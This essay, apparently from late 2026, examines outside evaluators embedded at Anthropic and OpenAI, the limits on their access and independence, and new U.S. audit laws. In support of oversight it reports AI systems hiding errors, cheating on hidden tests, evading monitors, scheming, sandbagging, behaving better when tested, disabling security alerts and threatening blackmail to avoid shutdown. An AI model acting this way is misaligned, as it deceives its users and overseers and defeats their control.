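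Some warning signs show up only in training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. An outsider who could only question the finished model might never have learned of this. Apollo and OpenAI had also found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so good behaviour in a short test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

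### From testing models to inspecting companies

Assessors then began to examine the developers' own evidence. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR has since reviewed several more reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. This work is closer to an accountant's than to a product tester's, because METR was checking whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. But METR still relied largely on what Anthropic had written or chosen to answer.

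Assessors then began working inside the companies. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in July and August 2026 one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers at OpenAI had escorts and used the company's devices, which never left the building. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

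METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the repairs. The 61-page report went only to OpenAI. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information that METR and Redwood couldn't then disclose separately. The exercise probably helped OpenAI a good deal, but an outsider would have found it hard to tell how bad the monitoring had been.

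### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together. They spent six days on site, or at most 18 person-days. METR wasn't paid for the investigation and, according to its *Featured Research*, doesn't accept compensation for such work, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage.

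According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the analysis they had delegated to AI agents was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Rereading a random sample by hand would catch some of these mistakes. If agents misread 5% of the transcripts, a person who rereads 60 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and can then estimate how common mistakes are. A sample is much less likely to uncover something rare. If a single transcript out of 10,000 explains why the agents attacked and the AI reader misses it, there is only a 0.6% chance that it's among the 60. So an investigator needs time to follow leads, as well as permission to see the files.

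### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would do the same. In the week Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

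On 14 October METR published a proposal for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows the material to METR, which can tell the public what it concludes and why.

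OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November. They differ by assessor, and Apollo has described its own in the most detail, in an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes at length. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Systems and data | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Models, code, training data and results relevant to agreed claims and periods |
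| What the developer can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions in two reports |
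| Redactions | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| What the assessor can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

Both agreements improve on the summer's exercise at OpenAI because the assessors can now discuss what the developer has removed. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold or redact material merely because it is unfavourable. But "confidential information" covers far more than a short list of categories, and Apollo may have to publish a conclusion without the evidence for it. Readers would then have to take Apollo's word instead of OpenAI's, which is an improvement only if they trust Apollo.

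Anthropic's list of exclusions is short, but it includes a significant item, the model's architecture, or design. A new design might let a model do more of its reasoning internally instead of in text that people can read. Anyone judging whether monitors would catch a deceptive model would want to know that. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that this is a common sticking point, because the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to the risk.

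Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for its assessors, and METR is the only one at the top. Assessors at the middle level receive more information than those at the bottom and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. SecureBio, at the bottom level, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

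Anthropic sets four conditions for outside evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio lacks the last of these. There is good reason for caution in its field, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But Anthropic could deal with that danger through narrow redactions, as it does with METR.

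OpenAI's three other assessors also have different arrangements:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second test of its monitors.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It gets only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.
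- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers fix problems. It will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire can make a company's models safer by helping to repair them, but it is badly placed to tell the public whether the repairs are good enough, because it would in effect be assessing its own work.

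### Can six people keep up?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Anthropic's arrangement gives six people an employee's access, and he expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with it. He still prefers six people to none, but wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

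The new teams are nevertheless much larger than earlier ones. Six Apollo researchers working for four months can do about 500 days of work, nearly thirty times as much as the Hugging Face investigators could do on site. Apollo is also looking at a narrower question, whether models could covertly subvert OpenAI's intentions without its safeguards detecting it. Five hundred days seems reasonable for that question, but would be too little for a general verdict on whether OpenAI is safe.

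The comparison with banks also fails in a way that more staff wouldn't fix. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove the examiners.

### What employees can tell an assessor

Some of the most useful evidence may come from conversations with developers' employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI's terms make this harder, because if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with METR, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

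Apollo also can't publish what an approved employee says unless it establishes the finding independently or gets a formal attestation, a statement in which OpenAI confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a week in August. Apollo can report the outage if it finds the gap in the monitor's logs. If it has no such logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the outage. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

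The rule is partly sensible, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a careful assessor would look for confirmation anyway. But the rule also gives the assessed party some control over evidence against it, and readers have to guess what a refusal means.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose a fifth of the statements Apollo wants confirmed are damaging, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 90% of those. If it also refuses 30% of the harmless ones, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance that the statement was damaging from 20% to 43%. If it refuses only 5% of the harmless ones, the chance rises to 82%. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it asked for and how many it got.

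Employees also have to feel safe talking to assessors. Before the November announcement, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they worried the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The NPR report doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, and Korbak's role alone doesn't show that he was fired for helping outsiders. Still, colleagues who don't know the reasons may become more careful about what they say to an assessor, and the assessor would have trouble noticing.

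### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Von Arx says the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to quietly abandon. Mowshowitz also thinks the terms fall short, but he is more sympathetic because nobody forced OpenAI to let the assessors in. OpenAI presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

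OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

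The reply about standards is true but explains little. A month earlier, METR had published a detailed proposal that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its own arrangement with METR would be less extensive than the proposal.

Security is a better defence. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. METR, one of the evaluators, also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. But Anthropic has secrets to protect too, and it has given METR's team access much like that of its own risk staff. So it seems Altman could have kept his promise, at least with one small team.

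### Who pays the assessors?

Under Anthropic's condition of independence, evaluators shouldn't have financial ties to the developer, such as shares in it or funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR meets this condition more easily than a large commercial consultancy like Accenture would, although the free tokens it receives are also a benefit. Mother Jones and NPR examined OpenAI's agreements, but neither reports whether Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire receives a fee.

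An assessor's ownership can matter even if no developer pays it a fee. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can have shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but the owners of any assessor that a developer might buy have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. A rule against holding the developer's shares does not remove that reason.

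METR has enough money to manage without fees. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Donors may influence its outlook, as Bak-Coleman suspects, but a developer can't threaten METR with bankruptcy.

### Dependence without a fee

A developer can still refuse to give METR access. METR plans to spend its new money on projects that include evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents, and it can do little of this work properly without access to the companies concerned.

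The small number of developers makes this worse. An auditor in Gujarat with forty clients would lose 2.5% of them by offending the owners of one factory. An AI assessor that works with four developers would lose a quarter of its access by offending one, and that may be the developer whose models most need watching.

Even an assessor that cares only about safety can feel this pressure. Suppose it expects to do five more reviews at a company and believes that each will make the company's models safer. If blunt wording in the current report would raise the chance of being shut out from 10% to 30%, it would mean one fewer future review on average. The assessor could conclude that softer wording does more good, and the temptation is stronger the more useful it thinks its future reviews will be. The Hugging Face investigators have said that such concerns affected how they drafted their report.

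The prospect of more access can have the same effect. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the current review. Anthropic may intend only to judge SecureBio's competence, but SecureBio knows that Anthropic will have read its findings before deciding. This makes the offer rather like a bonus paid at the client's discretion. OpenAI expects its relationships with its four assessors to deepen over time, which puts them in a similar position. Developers could avoid this by setting the conditions for greater access in advance, or by committing to several rounds of assessment before the first begins.

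Assessors have some bargaining power. Companies that have publicly promised outside scrutiny would be embarrassed if a respected assessor left and explained why. METR can compare how two rival companies treat it, and Apollo can publicly explain the terms and limits of its work. Anthropic's concessions in October suggest that developers will compromise, though the concessions don't show what persuaded the company.

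Some evidence also suggests that criticism doesn't automatically end an assessor's relationship with a developer. OpenAI invited METR back after METR and Redwood had found holes in its monitoring, and the new agreement covers the same subject. But OpenAI could use those findings to make repairs, and the public saw only a summary. A developer would find it much harder to invite back an assessor whose published report had stopped it from releasing a model.

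## By what criteria are AI risk claims judged?

An assessor inside an AI company still has to decide what evidence would show that the company's claim is false, and the companies often give little help. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing them has run ahead of the science, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. For example, when GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI described its safeguards as "designed to be resilient against determined and adaptive misuse". A successful attack wouldn't refute that, because it only describes what the designers intended. If OpenAI had instead claimed that ten skilled attackers with two weeks each would fail to get a working cyberweapon out of the model, an assessor could have tested the claim by hiring ten such attackers.

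### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

The three kinds of risk claim, about capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, call for different evidence.

One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something. It's much harder to show that it can't, because a failure may only mean that the assessor gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An assessor who only asks questions will underestimate a model that can also write and run programs. Switching off the safeguards also helps, since assessors can mistake a refusal to answer for an inability to answer.

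To assess a tendency, the assessor needs to know how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing no attempts, yet a company that gives the model a million tasks a month will have about 100 incidents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways of looking for such behaviour: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and real use, and AI agents that keep altering a situation to see whether the model will misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. The agents can uncover rare failures, but their results don't show how common those failures are, because the agents search specifically for situations that produce them.

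To check a safeguard, an assessor has to attack it the way a model or its user would if they were trying to get past it. METR and Redwood Research did this with OpenAI's monitors in the summer of 2026. Watching a well-behaved model would have taught them little about the monitors, because such a model does nothing for the monitors to catch.

A developer may not need all three kinds of claim. If a model is too weak to do serious damage, its tendencies hardly matter. Largely for this reason, METR (2026) focused on capability when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, though it expected tendencies to become more important as models improve. Developers will then have to argue that a capable model wouldn't do harm, or couldn't get away with it, and both are harder to show than a lack of capability.

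### Eleven hours or 270?

Even capability can be hard to measure. METR tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a human would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR times people on a set of software tasks, measures how often the model succeeds at each, and fits a curve to the results. The success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

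Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it planted code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would score its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on what it did with these attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
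|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate already far outside the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of each length:

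| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops from 70% on 4-hour tasks to 40% on 16-hour tasks, which puts the 50% horizon at about 10 hours (interpolating on a logarithmic scale). If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls below 70%, so the horizon lies beyond the longest task and any figure for it is an extrapolation. If the assessor discards the runs with cheating, the horizon is about 24 hours, but only three of the 64-hour runs remain. If one more of those three had succeeded, this horizon would also lie beyond the longest task.

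It isn't obvious which treatment is right. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut. Counting it as success mixes skill at the task with skill at breaking the test. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes they resemble the others, but a model probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard. METR did not call any of its three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it without data on several informative long tasks, and it believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how much a model cheats.

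Witkin objects to the tasks themselves. A computer scores all of them, few penalize mistakes, and none involves cooperating or competing with other agents. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers or become dangerous. That seems too strong, since artificial tasks can still show which of two models is more capable. But the comparison becomes unreliable if one model cheats much more than the other, and automatic scoring probably makes cheating easier, because a person reading the submissions would be more likely to notice one that attacked the scoring system.

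### Thresholds that developers write

METR's measurement of Sol hadn't worked, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. It didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

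This was a judgment, like IMF staff's decisions to depart from their model's result, and it seems reasonable. But OpenAI had written the threshold, supplied some of the evidence, and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of OpenAI's review, and that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

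OpenAI also sets its own Critical level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic sets two levels of its own for chemical and biological weapons. A company that writes a threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, and decides what happens next largely controls the verdict unless an outsider can check its judgment. Outsiders may not get enough time to do that. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to spend five business days testing the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model, but it reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

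Other reviewers have had only the company's own account to work from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Reviewers in this position can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence they were given, but they can't easily tell whether the company left something out.

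Developers had reason to write the first thresholds themselves, since they know their models best and there were no common rules. But a company can choose a threshold it expects to stay below, or one so vague that nobody can show it has been crossed, as happened with the IMF's lending criteria. Separate thresholds also make companies hard to compare. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what developers disclose to the assessor and the public.

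### Trying to prove a claim wrong

Apollo Research's project at OpenAI looks more promising because it starts from specific claims that an assessor can try to prove wrong. Apollo's two reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers can distinguish a claim that survived a test from one that nobody tested. All four claims concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz quotes them, and it's fairly clear what would count against each:

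1. "Training did not incentivize subversion." According to UA.News, Apollo will see records of the model's reasoning and rewards during training, and can question versions saved along the way. It would count against the claim if the model had earned higher rewards when it concealed a shortcut, especially if later versions concealed shortcuts more often.
2. "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion." (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A realistic test that repeatedly led the model to work against its developers would refute this.
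3. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use." One genuine attempt in OpenAI's logs would be enough.
4. "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable." This fails if a model can subvert its developers' intentions without leaving any sign in its reasoning, or if the monitors miss signs that are there.

Deciding whether an incident was subversion may be harder than finding the incident. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to the alerts. That sounds like a misunderstanding, but an agent trying to escape notice might do the same thing.

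After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed questions to help tell the difference, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. They include how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether copies of the model colluded. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Apollo would do well to settle its definition of subversion before it examines such incidents.

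Tests can also push a model so hard that the result means little. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair if he shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. They defended this as a way of showing what a model might do in particular circumstances. A control would be the same scenario without the planned shutdown. If the model threatened the user just as often, the planned shutdown couldn't explain the threats.

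The claim that models have behaved well in internal use rests on a clean record, so it depends on the claim about how reliably monitors detect misbehaviour. If models had made three attempts and the monitors caught half of all attempts, there would be a one in eight chance that all three went undetected. With monitors that catch 90%, the chance would be one in 1,000.

Starting from agreed claims also leaves out some risks. None of Apollo's four claims is about people misusing a model, for example. METR's October proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, starts instead from questions that METR thinks the public needs more evidence about. Assessors would look at a developer's internal incidents, ask whether its agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and estimate how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. They would also ask whether training may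 be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

A change in the number of incidents is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, it's hard to see what number of incidents would count against OpenAI.

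METR says assessors need deep access to internal systems to tell real improvement from concealment, and traditional pre-release tests don't give them that access. One useful check would be to keep a separate monitor whose findings never influence training. If it still found misbehaviour after the monitors used in training stopped finding any, the model would probably have learned to hide from them.

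### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo on tests for scheming and an early method of reducing it. The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions such as lying or deliberately underperforming. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, in tests across more than 180 environments.

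But the models' written reasoning often included speculation that they were being tested, and the training made this speculation more explicit. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed it and rarer when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

Evaluation awareness makes a pass much less informative. Suppose a trustworthy model passes a test 95% of the time, and an untrustworthy one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. If the untrustworthy model recognises 80% of tests and behaves as well as the trustworthy one on those, it passes 80% of the time overall. The test is then as lenient as Assessor B in the earlier example, so a pass is only weak evidence that a model is trustworthy, though a failure is still strong evidence that it isn't.

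Researchers disagree about how serious this already is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI thinks researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching them, according to a statement quoted by NPR. Alex Mallen of Redwood sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Both could be right, because Mallen is describing today's models and Selsam is worried about a trend.

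More recently, OpenAI compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in similar real use. Models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they know they are being tested. OpenAI thinks the difference depends partly on what the model believes the test is measuring. For instance, a model that thinks it is being tested on skill might ignore a warning in order to finish the task. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

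OpenAI also tries to make its tests more realistic by having different models continue real conversations from which identifying details have been removed. For tasks that involve tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in these responses can reveal that the task is a test, and models are getting better at spotting them.

Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that outside evaluators should have access to a model's internal workings, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Evaluators with this access could alter the internal signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

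Developers may report good results and also claim that their tests would have caught any serious problem. Anthropic concluded, with only moderate confidence, that its Mythos Preview model probably "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood Research quotes this claim and argues that developers overstate how reliable current assessments are.

An outsider could test the claim somewhat as the engineering colleges tested Gujarat's auditors, by giving the developer's testers a model with a flaw they haven't been told about. OpenAI and Apollo have already made such a model. They gave it the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", and adversarial prompts could still bring the goal out after further training had suppressed it. If testers found nine out of ten planted flaws, outsiders would have some reason to trust them when they reported finding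 nothing, though flaws that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find.

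## Who would appoint, pay and license AI assessors under the new laws and proposals?

Nearly every check that outsiders made on AI companies in 2026 required the company's consent, as does planting flaws to test a developer's testers. The agreements with METR and Apollo are voluntary, and so is the White House Accord that OpenAI cites in support of its own. American lawmakers have begun to make some checks compulsory. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, California will set rules for auditors, and a bill in Congress would license some auditors. Under all three, the developer would still normally choose and pay its assessor.

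### Illinois: a yearly audit against the company's own rules

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework explaining how they identify and control catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, for instance by helping to build a weapon or by escaping control. From January 2028 these companies must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied.

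The company may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The ban on financial interests clearly covers owning shares, but it's less clear whether it covers an auditor that earns most of its income by selling the company other services. The audit provisions also don't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, whereas even Gujarat's old rules set a limit.

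The access rules are better than most that developers have agreed to voluntarily. Auditors are entitled to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published, though the company may make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, so they might not see what the company removed.

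The auditor reports whether the company met the Act's requirements and followed its own framework. The main weakness is that the company sets the risk thresholds in that framework. It can also weaken a commitment it can't keep, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

A bad audit doesn't by itself stop a company from releasing a model. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes, so the embarrassment of a published failure would probably hurt it more than the fine.

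*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The paper also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the law. The companies may have found it easier to support because it lets them choose their own auditors.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

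In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, reproduced in its final form in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown the state they can assess AI risks. A verifier can take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result, but must be free of the company's control. The agency will also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in their audit reports.

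In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called SB 813's framework the first in the nation, though no company has to use it. The verifiers must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish what the verifiers find at a particular company.

The law may matter most in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. Under an earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have made a certificate from a lenient verifier very valuable. The final version gives developers less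 reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to invite any verifier at all.

The other law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell these audits. They may not audit their own work, so a firm that helped build a company's safeguards couldn't audit them. They may not assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Staff on an audit can't look for a job at the company while the audit is under way.

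Lawmakers dropped a rule from earlier drafts that would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. Auditors can't apply for a job there during the audit, but they can apply as soon as it ends. An auditor who plans to do so has a reason to go easy on the company, and the ban does little to change that.

Under AB 1405, a registered auditor's report must tell the company what the auditor couldn't examine and where its access was insufficient, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the report. The state can remove auditors who break the rules, after giving them a chance to correct the violation. Registration proves little about an auditor's skill, because auditors describe their own methods and qualifications, and the state publishes these descriptions with a notice that it isn't endorsing the auditors.

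### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further than either state. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need an assessment by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

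The licensed verifiers would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, not just whether it follows its own rules. The bill's test is whether the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $100 billion but might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected loss is $150 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

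An Under Secretary of Commerce would license a verifier after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. It might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, making it hard for readers to pick out the serious ones.

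Licensing would also give the government influence over verdicts. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would decide on licences, so an administration that wanted faster AI development could favour lenient verifiers. The bill provides for expert panels, but they would only advise on licences.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) puts the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules at $1 million per violation per day. According to BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. Without them, the government might be able to do little when a verifier reports a serious weakness that isn't yet an emergency.

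The bill was still at an early stage in September 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have a year to arrange their first compliance audit, so if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, audits would start at about the same time as under the Illinois law.

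| | California | Illinois | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | Developer; the largest must use a licensed verifier |
| Who pays? | Usually the developer | Developer | Usually the developer |
| Who vets the assessor? | State designates some and registers others | Developer, which must hire a competent one | Commerce Department licenses verifiers for the largest developers |
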